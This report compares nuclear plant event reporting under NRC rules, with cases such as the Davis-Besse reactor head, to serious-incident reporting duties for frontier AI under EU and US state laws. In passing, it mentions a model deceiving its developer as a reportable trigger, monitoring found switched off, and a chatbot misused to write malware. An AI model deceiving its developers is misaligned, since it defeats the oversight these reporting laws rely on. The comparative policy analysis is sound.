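# Event reporting at nuclear power plants and serious-incident reporting for frontier AI

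## Where the two reporting duties come from and who owes them

In incident reporting, the operator of a hazardous technology tells a public authority that something has gone wrong or nearly has. Federal rules have required American nuclear power plants to report significant events promptly since 1980. The companies that run the plants must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, within hours of certain events, and must later send a written report on many of them. Developers of the most capable AI models came under comparable duties much more recently. The European Union's obligations began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In both fields, much depends on the trigger, the condition in a rule that makes an event reportable.

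### The reactor licence

Operating a power reactor in the United States requires an NRC licence. An applicant submits a safety analysis report, which analyses the accidents the plant must withstand and identifies the equipment and starting conditions that keep it safe. The plant's technical specifications are the operating limits and conditions derived from that analysis. In an example from an NRC training text, if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specification sets that pressure as the limit. The federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications* requires every power reactor licence to include these specifications, which are attached to the operating licence once the Commission approves them.

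Some of these specifications are safety limits, which are bounds on process variables, such as pressure, that protect the physical barriers holding in the radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Commission agrees. Automatic protective devices are set to act before the plant reaches a safety limit.

Other specifications cover equipment that may be idle. A "limiting condition for operation" is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run. If an emergency generator is out of order, the operator must follow the permitted remedy or shut down, even if every pressure and temperature in the reactor is normal. Operators find many such faults through the tests and inspections that surveillance requirements oblige them to carry out.

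### Three Mile Island and the rule of 1980

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Afterwards, NRC staff had dedicated telephone lines installed between every operating plant and the NRC Operations Center. Picking up the handset in a plant's control room immediately rang the phone at the center. The agency also sent bulletins and letters asking operators to call within one hour of the time a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition.

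Despite the requests in the bulletins, operators in several instances did not report significant events at once. The NRC's *Notification of Significant Events* (1980) attributes this to the bulletins, which imposed no legal requirement and did not describe the reportable events in enough detail. The Commission therefore wrote a binding rule, 10 CFR 50.72 (section 50.72 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). It waived the usual prior public comment and put the rule into force on 29 February 1980.

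The rule listed twelve types of event that required a telephone call within one hour. They included exceeding a safety limit, the start of an emergency plan, sabotage, uncontrolled radioactive releases, serious injuries on site, and strikes by operators or guards. One item covered a staff error or faulty procedure that "could prevent" a safety function, meaning a task the plant must always be able to perform, such as shutting down or removing heat. An operator could therefore have to call the NRC about something that had not yet caused any physical disturbance. For four of the twelve types, including sabotage and any loss of controlled conditions, the operator also had to keep the line open until the NRC agreed to close it.

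Congress reinforced the duty in the NRC's authorization act for fiscal year 1980. Under the act, every commercial power reactor licence had to require immediate notice of any accident that could release fission products above the normal limits. Breaching this condition could be grounds for revoking the licence. The provision did not cover research and test reactors, which hold a different class of licence.

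### Two reports for two purposes

Three years of calls showed that the 1980 list was too broad in places. The NRC's *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* (1983) describes required calls that were of no use to the agency, including reports of a worker who went to hospital with chest pains, a security computer that failed for a few minutes, and a small rise on a vent monitor when radiation was still 100,000 times below the permitted level. The 1983 revision removed such cases and sorted the rest by urgency.

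The Commission kept the one-hour deadline for emergencies and for events that might become emergencies. It refused to go below an hour because it did not want to distract operators in the first critical minutes. It allowed four hours for less urgent events, including most sudden reactor shutdowns, partly because the people who had been on shift would probably still be there to make the call, with the facts fresh in their minds. A later amendment added an eight-hour category. The call made under this rule is an event notification, which the NRC uses to decide whether it must act at once or answer public alarm.

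Because a telephone call made within hours can seldom explain why something happened, the second rule of 1983, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a licensee event report (LER), a detailed written account now due within 60 days of discovery. The NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983) shows that the Commission considered initial deadlines of 15 and 30 days, and chose 30 after many commenters asked for no less. LERs already existed, but the new rule replaced the earlier arrangements with a single set of requirements for all operating plants. The Commission wanted the reports for engineering studies, trend analysis and finding accident precursors, which are events that could have led to something worse.

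Both rules took effect on 1 January 1984, as the NRC had told the industry in *Reporting Requirements of 10 CFR Part 50, Sections 50.72 and 50.73* (1983). The rules overlap, but some events require only a call and others only a written report. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for its own staff, lists these two groups under separate headings.

The NRC left one kind of information, data on component reliability, outside the compulsory system. Plants had supplied this data voluntarily and unevenly. The NRC considered requiring it, but the industry objected. In 1981 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body run by the utilities, took over the data system and agreed to check its members' participation during its audits. The NRC accepted this arrangement but warned that it might write a further rule if participation fell short. Voluntary reporting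 therefore survived for routine data, under the threat of regulation, but the NRC had already tried and abandoned it for significant events.

### The European duty

The first of the AI duties to apply comes from the EU AI Act. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which are the most capable models on the European market. A model is presumed to be in this category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Article 55 applies regardless of the provider's revenue or where it is established.

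Such a provider must report serious incidents, which the Act defines mainly by harm that has occurred. The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce it took effect a year later, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

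Article 55 gives little detail on how to report. More is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter includes a commitment on serious incident reporting. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined to.

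Article 73 of the Act sets a second incident-reporting duty, for "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Reports under it go to national market surveillance authorities. The dates for the two duties are easy to confuse. The delays in the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, concern the rules on high-risk systems and do not affect the August 2025 date for general-purpose models.

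### The American state laws

In the United States, the duties come from state laws. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law on "the same core regulatory template", with definitions and thresholds that closely follow the other two. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires independent audits.

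The template defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It defines a *large* frontier developer as a developer of such a model whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

California requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents, the state laws' counterpart to the European serious incident. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reads the Illinois Act the same way. A small company that trained a very large model would still have to report its incidents. The revenue threshold matters for other obligations, such as publishing a safety framework, the developer's own document on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it applies. Summaries of these laws often omit this distinction. The Illinois Senate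 Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), for example, presents the Illinois Act as a law for large developers.

| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | 2 August 2025 |
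| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations) | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Developers under thresholds modelled on California's | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, under thresholds modelled on California's | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

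The New York date comes from the title of an alert by the law firm Wiley, listed in AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026*. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, many of the Illinois law's substantive obligations begin only in 2028. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force in early December 2026. A developer that sells the same model in Europe and across the United States will soon owe reports on a single event to at least five public bodies, while a reactor operator calls one NRC Operations Center.

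### Whether federal law will displace the state duties

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the state laws as an emerging "de facto national framework". Whether that framework survives depends on Congress, because a valid federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. The Trump administration has sought pre-emption for a year, but Congress has not yet passed such a law.

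Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts to override state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and it withheld certain federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override some conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. No court has yet ruled on the commission's theory, and the state reporting duties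 remain in force for now.

A bill in the House of Representatives bears on them more directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft in June 2026 that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is narrower than the administration's measures. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Its effect on a duty already in force, such as California's, would depend largely on whether a court counted that duty as new. Trahan's explanation of the bill, published on 19 November, instead calls for a federal floor, under which more protective state laws would survive. The floor is the likelier version in the House because Democrats take control there in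 January 2027.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report incidents to a public authority. Its six signatories include Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These headline commitments do not include incident reporting to a public authority. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to the companies to "police yourselves". Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

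### A report against a licence, and a report without one

A reactor operator reports to the body that licensed the plant, and this is a larger difference than those in thresholds and recipients. The NRC has read the safety analysis and approved the technical specifications, so it and the operator work from the same written account of how the plant should be. When a caller reports that equipment is out of service, the duty officer can look up what the licence requires of it. Because notification is a condition of the licence, an operator that fails to report risks losing its permission to run the plant.

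None of the AI laws described here requires a developer to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. The closest equivalent to a plant's technical specifications is the safety framework, which the developer writes itself. In California a large developer must publish its framework and follow it, but no official approves the contents, and the company may change them if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Signatories of the European Code send their frameworks to the AI Office, which does not have to approve them before a model goes on sale. The Illinois audits will bring in an outside examiner, but not a regulator that sets the limits. A plant operator who finds a backup pump out of order can look up the specification that requires it, whereas an AI developer that finds its monitoring has been switched off for a week has only its own framework to consult, which may not mention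 monitoring.

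## What makes a reactor event reportable

To decide whether an event is reportable, a reactor operator checks it against two lists of triggers. The list for telephone calls is in 10 CFR 50.72, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, and the list for written reports is in 10 CFR 50.73. The table groups the triggers from both lists by kind of event and shows what determines whether an event of each kind is reportable. Only the trigger for radioactive releases specifies a quantity that someone has to measure.

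| Kind of event | Call (50.72) | Written report (50.73) | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive release | None of its own | (a)(2)(viii) | A measured concentration |
| Operation the technical specifications prohibit | None | (a)(2)(i)(B) | The licence |
| Emergency departure from the specifications | (b)(1) | (a)(2)(i)(C) | The licence |
| Shutdown the specifications require | (b)(2)(i) | (a)(2)(i)(A) | The licence |
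| Start of a safety system | (b)(2)(iv), (b)(3)(iv) | (a)(2)(iv) | Whether a listed system started, and why |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | (b)(3)(v) | (a)(2)(v) | The safety analysis and engineering judgement |
| One cause disabling several sets of equipment | None | (a)(2)(vii), (a)(2)(ix) | The plant's design and engineering judgement |
| Seriously degraded barrier, or unanalysed condition | (b)(3)(ii) | (a)(2)(ii) | The safety analysis and engineering judgement |
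| Threat to the plant, or serious hampering of its staff | None | (a)(2)(iii), (a)(2)(x) | Engineering judgement |
| Major loss of emergency assessment, response or communications | (b)(3)(xiii) | None | The emergency plan and engineering judgement |
| News release or notice to another agency | (b)(2)(xi) | None | The operator's decision to tell someone else |
| Contaminated person taken to hospital | (b)(3)(xii) | None | The journey itself |

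Section 50.72(a) also requires the operator to call whenever it declares an emergency under its emergency plan. These plans have four classes of emergency, from an "unusual event" to a general emergency.

### Releases above a numerical limit

Under paragraph (a)(2)(viii) of the NRC rule on written reports, the operator must report a release of radioactive material into air or water if its concentration, averaged over one hour, exceeds 20 times the limit for that substance in federal radiation rules. This threshold applies to airborne material in areas where the plant does not restrict access, and to liquid at the point where it enters a river, lake or sea.

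The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (NUREG-1022, Revision 3, 2013) explain how to apply both lists and work through dozens of examples. For a 15-minute release, the operator divides the concentration by four to get the hourly figure. In one example, a leaking tube and poor venting let contaminated steam out of an auxiliary boiler. Rain brought the contamination down on roofs and yards and washed it through a storm drain into a lake. The water entering the lake held 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ microcuries of caesium-137 per millilitre, more than 20 times the limit, so the operator had to submit a written report.

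Even when radioactive material is released, NRC staff care most about the breakdown in the operator's controls that let it out, rather than harm to the public. The reporting threshold is therefore lower than the one in the general radiation-reporting rules.

### Departures from the technical specifications

Paragraph (a)(2)(i)(B) requires a written report of any operation or condition that the plant's technical specifications prohibited. The numerical limits are in the specifications rather than the paragraph, and they cover pressures, temperatures and, very often, how many hours equipment may be out of service. An operator that exceeds that time must file a report, even if nobody knew about the fault until later.

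The guidelines describe a standby component that was allowed to be out of service for seven days, after which the plant had eight hours to shut down. A routine test showed that the component did not work, and records showed that maintenance staff had assembled it wrongly 30 days earlier. The plant had run normally all month and had never needed the component, but the event was reportable because 30 days is longer than seven days and eight hours. It would not have been reportable if staff had found and fixed the fault within the permitted time.

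Some reports under this paragraph concern minor events. Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station's *Licensee Event Report (LER)* (2002) describes a human error involving the system that filters air from the fuel handling area. The system could still do its job, and the station rated the event as having low safety significance, but it reported the event because the specifications prohibited the condition.

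Three exceptions remove the most trivial cases. An operator need not report a breach of an administrative specification, such as an unapproved change to the plant's organisation chart. It also need not report a late test if staff then carry it out and the equipment passes, or a past condition if the NRC has since revised the specification to allow it. Under both rules, most events are also exempt if they happened more than three years before anyone discovered them, but this cut-off does not apply when a plant exceeds one of its safety limits.

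Shutdowns that the specifications require have their own reporting rule. The operator must report by phone when the shutdown begins, and in writing if it is completed. At one plant running at full power, a battery charger failed a test, and the specifications allowed two hours to restore it. Staff could not fix it in time and began to reduce power. They finished the repair when the reactor was at 96 per cent and stopped the shutdown, so the operator had to make the call but not write the report. If managers choose to shut down for a repair that they could have completed within the permitted time, neither duty applies.

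Federal rules let staff depart from the specifications in an emergency when they must act immediately to protect people and can see no permitted action that would protect them equally well. Any such departure requires a call and a written report. It is also the only event classed as non-emergency that still requires the most urgent type of call.

### The start of a safety system

On 27 February 2002, workers at San Onofre in California were testing equipment in the switchyard, which connects the plant to the grid, when a live section tripped and Unit 3 lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically from full power and emergency feedwater began to flow. The diesel generators also started, but they didn't have to supply power because Unit 2 had taken over the load. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 28, 2002* (2002), the operator said that all systems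 had worked as required. The operator still had to notify the NRC, and it cited paragraph (b)(2)(iv)(B) for the reactor shutdown and (b)(3)(iv)(A) for the other systems.

The Commission wants these reports because the listed systems exist to limit the consequences of serious events. They should work when needed, and that should not be often. A system usually starts when an instrument reading reaches a set point, but the start itself triggers the report, even if a person ordered it. If control room staff shut down the reactor by hand because they expect an automatic shutdown, the operator must report it as it would an automatic one. The operator must also call if staff blocked the pumps when a genuine signal should have sent emergency cooling water into the reactor.

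Safety systems also start by mistake and in tests, so the rules exempt many starts from some or all reporting. A start, which the rules call an actuation, is valid if it results from real plant conditions or from a deliberate manual command outside a planned test, and invalid otherwise. An operator need not telephone about an invalid actuation unless it shuts down a running reactor. The operator must still report most invalid actuations within 60 days, but can usually do so by telephone instead of in writing. This duty does not apply if staff had already properly taken the system out of service or if the system had already done its job.

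In two examples from the NRC guidelines, a shutdown system was triggered without moving any control rods, but only the second event was reportable. In the first, a false signal triggered the system at a plant with no fuel in the reactor, where staff had already disconnected the system from the control rods. In the second, the water level in the reactor vessel of a plant that was already shut down fell for unknown reasons and triggered the same kind of system. All the control rods were already in place, but the operator still had to call the NRC and submit a written report because the water level really had fallen.

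The filter for planned tests exempts a start only if a procedure or similar document shows that staff expected that particular start. Before one maintenance job, the crew recognised that a temporary wire might well lose contact and set off several systems, so they noted this in the work request and briefed the control room. The wire did lose contact. The operator did not have to call, because the actuations were invalid, but it did have to report them within 60 days, because staff had thought them likely without definitely expecting them.

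Another operator misapplied this filter. A breaker fault stopped both pumps that circulate water through a reactor, and plant staff shut the reactor down by hand, as a written procedure required. The operator reported the event, then withdrew the report because it considered a shutdown under a written procedure to be planned. NRC staff concluded that the shutdown was reportable because, although the procedure existed in advance, a fault had forced plant staff to use it.

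### Conditions that could have prevented a safety function

Paragraphs 50.72(b)(3)(v) and 50.73(a)(2)(v) cover any event or condition that "could have prevented" any of four safety functions: shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. NRC staff take "could have" to mean a reasonable expectation that the equipment would have failed.

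The operator of Wolf Creek, a plant in Kansas, made such a call in January 2002. Staff had found worn tubes in the heat exchangers that cool one of the plant's two emergency diesel generators, and then similar wear in the other's. The plant was running at full power, and both generators were soon back in service. The operator called because, before the repairs, both generators might have failed after an earthquake of the size the plant was designed to survive. Two months later, the plant's engineers concluded that the wear had not been severe enough to cause such a failure, and the operator withdrew the report. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 6, 2002* (2002) includes both the original call and the withdrawal.

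Whether a failure is reportable under these paragraphs depends mainly on redundancy. Most safety systems have two or more "trains", each a complete set of equipment that can normally do the whole job. If a single component fails and the other equipment in the same system is ready to work, the failure is not reportable. A backup in a different system does not count, so a plant that loses its own emergency power supply must report the loss even if the grid is still supplying power. Planned maintenance is also exempt, unless staff find a fault that would have disabled the system anyway.

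The redundancy filter depends on whether a failure was isolated, and one example in the guidelines shows that the answer can depend on the maintenance procedure even when the hardware is in the same state. A standby pump seizes in a test, and staff find the wrong lubricant in it. If the second pump contains the same lubricant, the event is reportable, although the second pump never failed. If the second pump has the right lubricant, staff must ask whether it could have received the wrong one. The error is not reportable if the procedure required a test of the first pump before anyone touched the second, and that test exposed the mistake. It is reportable if the procedure specified the wrong lubricant for both pumps, and staff discovered the problem only when the plant needed the first pump and it failed.

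A plant may therefore exceed a numerical limit without having to report it. In another example, a pressure switch acted at 853 pounds per square inch, although the technical specifications set it at 825, with a tolerance of 15. The plant didn't have to report the drift because the other switches worked. It would have had to if this type of switch tended to drift, because it used the same type in several safety systems.

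Operators have filtered out events they should have reported. In 1985 the NRC described a plant where one control rod stuck during a test with the reactor running. Further tests found three more rods that would not insert and eleven that hesitated. The operator treated each as a separate random failure and decided that none was reportable. Oil had contaminated the compressed air supply and was causing the valves that release the rods to fail. In the NRC's view, one stuck rod need not cast doubt on the others, but several do, even before anyone knows the cause.

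Two further paragraphs deal directly with shared causes. Paragraph 50.73(a)(2)(vii) applies when a single cause disables independent trains, and the operator must report this even if a third train was still available. At one plant, barnacles and other marine growth clogged an emergency water pump, and three days later staff found a second pump in the same state. Paragraph (a)(2)(ix) extends the duty to trains in different systems that may not be independent, such as valves on the same electrical supply. It exempts normal wear and any shared dependence included in the approved design. For example, the operator does not have to report that two heat exchangers in different systems need cleaning if the need arises when expected under the maintenance schedule.

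### Degraded barriers and unanalysed conditions

Three principal barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water, and the containment building. An operator must report by phone and then in writing when the plant's condition, including these barriers, is "seriously degraded". Neither rule defines the phrase. The NRC guidelines apply it when a problem with materials causes abnormal damage to, or stress on, a barrier. At one plant, staff expected to find 6 to 12 failed fuel rods after a period of operation. They found about 300, spread across 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies, because metal debris from an earlier repair had worn holes in the cladding. The event was reportable because the failures were widespread and far exceeded what staff had expected.

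The second half of the same trigger covers an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety. Conditions that are literally unanalysed are common. At any moment a plant may have two unrelated pieces of safety equipment out of service, a combination that its safety analysis never considered. The Commission recognised this in 1983 and asked for reports only if the pieces worked together or the combination significantly compromised safety. Gas pockets in cooling pipes are reportable if they could hinder the removal of heat from the core, but not if analysis has shown that pockets of that size do not matter. Gas pockets in an instrument line are reportable if they cause a false reading and lead staff to misunderstand the state of the plant.

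This trigger depends heavily on the safety analysis behind the licence. Missing fire barriers are reportable if their absence means one fire could destroy both sets of equipment for shutting down the reactor. A single missing fire wrap on one set is not reportable if the other set is in a different fire area with the required separation.

### Threats, lost sirens and news releases

Storms, floods and nearby accidents are reportable under paragraph 50.73(a)(2)(iii), and fires or toxic gas inside the plant under paragraph 50.73(a)(2)(x), if they actually threaten the plant or significantly hamper its staff. To decide whether a tornado is reportable, the operator considers its size, location and path, and the guidelines say that "there are no prescribed limits". Laying sandbags as a precaution does not make a flood reportable. A snowstorm that keeps the next shift away for hours may be reportable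 if the people on duty become too tired to run the plant safely.

Paragraph 50.72(b)(3)(xiii) also requires a plant to call the NRC after a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency, respond off site or communicate, even if no accident has happened. Examples include losing many control room indicators at once and the failure of the sirens that warn people living nearby. The NRC deliberately set no percentage of failed sirens that would require a call, because losing 10 per cent of them in a town may matter more than losing half in open country. Each operator instead sets a threshold for its own surroundings. One past call came after bad weather cut the power to 12 of a county's 40 sirens.

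Under the news release trigger, 50.72(b)(2)(xi), the operator must call the NRC once it plans a news release or decides to notify another government agency about an event that concerns public health, the safety of people on site or the environment. The call gives the NRC time to prepare for questions. For example, between 17 January and 5 March 2002, the St. Lucie plant in Florida told the NRC about five sea turtles that staff had pulled from its intake canal, because its turtle permit required it to notify the state's wildlife officials each time. Minor oil spills and faulty aircraft warning lights do not require a call, even when the operator tells another agency about them.

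Paragraph (b)(3)(xii) requires a call if a worker taken to hospital is contaminated with radioactive material, or may be contaminated and staff have not yet been able to check.

### How operators are to use judgement

Because many triggers contain words such as "significantly" and "seriously", the NRC guidelines explain what counts as engineering judgement. It can be a documented analysis or the view of one technically qualified person, depending on how complex and serious the matter is. Either way, a logical line of thought must support it. NRC staff suggest, but do not require, that the operator record who made the judgement, when and on what basis. The Commission's policy is that an operator who doubts whether to report an unanalysed condition should report it.

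Operators do not have to search for hypothetical problems. When one operator asked whether the words "could have" required it to start a study of how its systems might interact, the NRC answered that it had to report only what it found in its ordinary work. Under the guidelines, operators must still report a reportable event if they have discussed it informally with the NRC's resident inspector, or if the inspector found it. Some plant staff had believed that either exempted them.

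A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.9, covers important information that the two lists miss. It requires an operator to tell the NRC about any information the operator has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. The Commission said that an operator cannot escape the rule by never "finding" information significant, and that the effort an operator puts into evaluating information can show how significant the operator thought it was.

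Once an operator has called the NRC about an event, 50.72(c) also requires it to report immediately any worsening of the plant's condition, the results of its assessments and information about plant behaviour "that is not understood". The operator cannot wait for a diagnosis before reporting such behaviour. Puzzling behaviour on its own does not require a call, because it is not on either list.

The NRC kept this approach when it wrote Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial nuclear plants. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* omits the triggers for news releases and safety functions from the telephone list. It keeps the triggers for seriously degraded barriers, unanalysed conditions and major losses of emergency capability. It also adds one for the unplanned movement of "a significant amount" of radioactive material,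 but does not define that amount.

### The Davis-Besse reactor head

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Staff had been measuring the leak rate for years without getting a clear warning from it.

The lid, or head, was 6.63 inches of steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it to carry the control rod drives. After other plants had found cracks in such nozzles, the NRC asked operators to inspect them, and Davis-Besse did so during a refuelling shutdown that began on 16 February. A visual check on 26 February was inconclusive because old deposits of boric acid, a chemical dissolved in the cooling water, covered the area. Ultrasonic tests the next day found cracks right through one nozzle, and later results showed such cracks in two more.

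On 5 March, workers were repairing nozzle 3 when their cutting machine rotated 15 degrees. The nozzle had tilted against its neighbour because the steel that should have held it was gone. They removed the nozzle, cleaned off the deposits and found a cavity 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide, where the steel had corroded through its full thickness. Only the lining remained, 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick, and it had bulged outwards by about an eighth of an inch. The NRC (2002) inspection team noted that the designers had never counted on the lining to hold pressure. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes the case as a near miss that workers discovered by chance. In an early briefing, the NRC put the probability of core damage at about one in a thousand.

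The inspectors concluded that cooling water had leaked through the cracked nozzles and that the boric acid in it had corroded the head over years. The plant's technical specifications allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, the metal that holds the cooling water in. They also set a limit on unidentified leakage, which is water that staff know is escaping but cannot trace. For American reactors of this type, that limit is usually one gallon per minute.

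Davis-Besse's readings stayed below that figure. The NRC's *Information Notice 2002-13* (2002) reports that unidentified leakage was normally under 0.1 gallons per minute until 1998. That October the operator changed some pipework so that water seeping past certain relief valves was also counted as unidentified leakage, and the total rose to about 0.8. The operator reversed the change in May 1999, but the reading fell only to about 0.2, roughly 0.1 above normal. Staff blamed the difference on the flanges that join the control rod drives to the nozzles, which had a history of leaking.

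The damage depended on where the water escaped and what it left behind, but the leak rate measured only how much escaped. A leak far below the numerical limit could deposit enough acid to destroy the steel around it. The plant could therefore meet its limit on unidentified leakage while violating the ban on any leakage through the pressure boundary, and the violation could not be detected from the leak rate.

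Boric acid also kept clogging the containment building's air coolers, and in mid-1999 the deposits turned rust-coloured. Staff attributed the colour to corrosion on the coolers and ageing of the deposits. They cleaned the coolers eight times between June 2000 and May 2001. Filters in the radiation monitors clogged too, and a laboratory analysis in November 1999 found iron oxide in them. None of these signs clearly met a reporting trigger on its own. The NRC concluded that such signs were not clear evidence of damage to the pressure boundary, although together they might have led staff to suspect it.

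The ultrasonic results made the event reportable. At 15:42 on 27 February, about two hours after its engineers had the data, the operator called the NRC to report the cracks under paragraph 50.72(b)(3)(ii)(A), which covers seriously degraded barriers. The NRC record of the call shows that the operator cited the specification that allows no pressure-boundary leakage. Nobody knew about the cavity yet, and the operator told the NRC about it between 6 and 10 March. The cavity fits the same paragraph because the vessel head is part of one of the three principal barriers. The operator declared no emergency, and the NRC's *Significant Metal Loss in Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) marks the emergency classification "Not Applicable".

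If the rules had relied on the measured leak rate alone, the operator would have had nothing to report even after the ultrasonic test. The broader trigger produced a report once engineers had evidence of damage to the barrier, but not in the years before, when staff had an innocent explanation for each sign and had not cleaned the head well enough to see the metal underneath.

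## What makes an AI incident reportable under current law

The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head hurt nobody, but the operator had to report it because a barrier had seriously degraded. Few reporting triggers in AI laws would cover a similar event. Most require harm to have already happened and leave the developer to work out whether its model contributed. Exceptions include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of a model, under European rules, and a model deceiving its developer under California and New York law.

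### The four harms in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

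The words "incident or malfunction" exclude very little. The Act does not define an incident, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to perform as well as the technical documentation specifies. The draft's examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Any widely used AI system will produce some of these, so whether an event is reportable depends almost entirely on whether it led to one of the four harms.

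The Commission wrote this draft for the separate reporting duty on high-risk systems. The digital omnibus postponed that duty, which will apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. The draft does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models, but it explains in detail the four harms that the Commission also applies to those models.

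The draft defines harm to health fairly broadly. It includes any condition that puts a person in hospital or keeps them there longer, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and serious psychological illness. It also includes treatment that prevented a life-threatening injury, so an incident may be reportable even if doctors acted in time.

The infrastructure harm is much narrower, because the disruption must be serious and irreversible. The draft's examples include contaminated water, patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace. A day-long blackout that ended when engineers restarted the grid would probably not be reportable, unless it also caused one of the other harms. A provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is irreversible should send an initial report.

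A breach of fundamental-rights obligations need not involve physical harm. The Act does not apply the word "serious" to such breaches, but the Commission reads the provision narrowly and would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The draft is not entirely consistent on scale, since its examples of indirect harm include a single person refused a loan because of a faulty score.

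For property, the draft's test is whether the damage has left the item unusable for its intended purpose. The cost of repair is not decisive but should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price, the only figure the draft gives for any of the four harms. For environmental harm, the draft refers to the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

### Direct and indirect causes

Under the draft's "but for" test, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the same form without it. An incident can also cause harm indirectly, through a human decision. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. A recruitment tool that discards qualified women indirectly causes discrimination, even though a person chooses from the remaining candidates.

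The Commission limits this chain to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm that results from a user's unexpected error does not count. This limit suits a product with a defined purpose, such as a scan reader, better than a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware is misusing it, but developers test for that misuse, so they could hardly call it unforeseeable.

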